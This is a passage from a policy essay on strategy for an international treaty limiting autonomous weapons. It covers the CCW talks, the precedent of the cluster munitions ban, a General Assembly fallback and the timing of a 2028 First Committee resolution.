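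Preparing such a move openly might also improve the talks in Geneva. The United States opposed CCW negotiations on cluster munitions at the end of 2006 but supported them by June 2007, four months after the first meeting of the Oslo Process. The outside process made the United States willing to discuss limits, although it did not bring the country into the ban. The ban's supporters rejected the CCW draft that followed in 2011 as too weak. The tactic therefore works only if supporters of a ban can tell a serious offer from an attempt to delay them.

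If the General Assembly's larger membership produces too weak a text, willing states could still agree on a treaty among themselves. This would suit a narrow prohibition, such as the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because a small group could agree on it quickly and refuse to buy weapons that violate it. Such a treaty would do less to restrain the United States, Russia or China in a major war. That is the strongest reason to keep negotiating in the CCW for now.

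The First Committee votes in late October or early November, and CCW members usually hold their annual meeting later in November. If supporters wait to see whether CCW members accept a text in 2028, they will miss that year's First Committee vote and have to wait a year for the next one. To avoid that delay, they would have to submit a resolution in October 2028 that opens negotiations in New York unless CCW members adopt a protocol the following month. They would need to start collecting votes for it in 2027.
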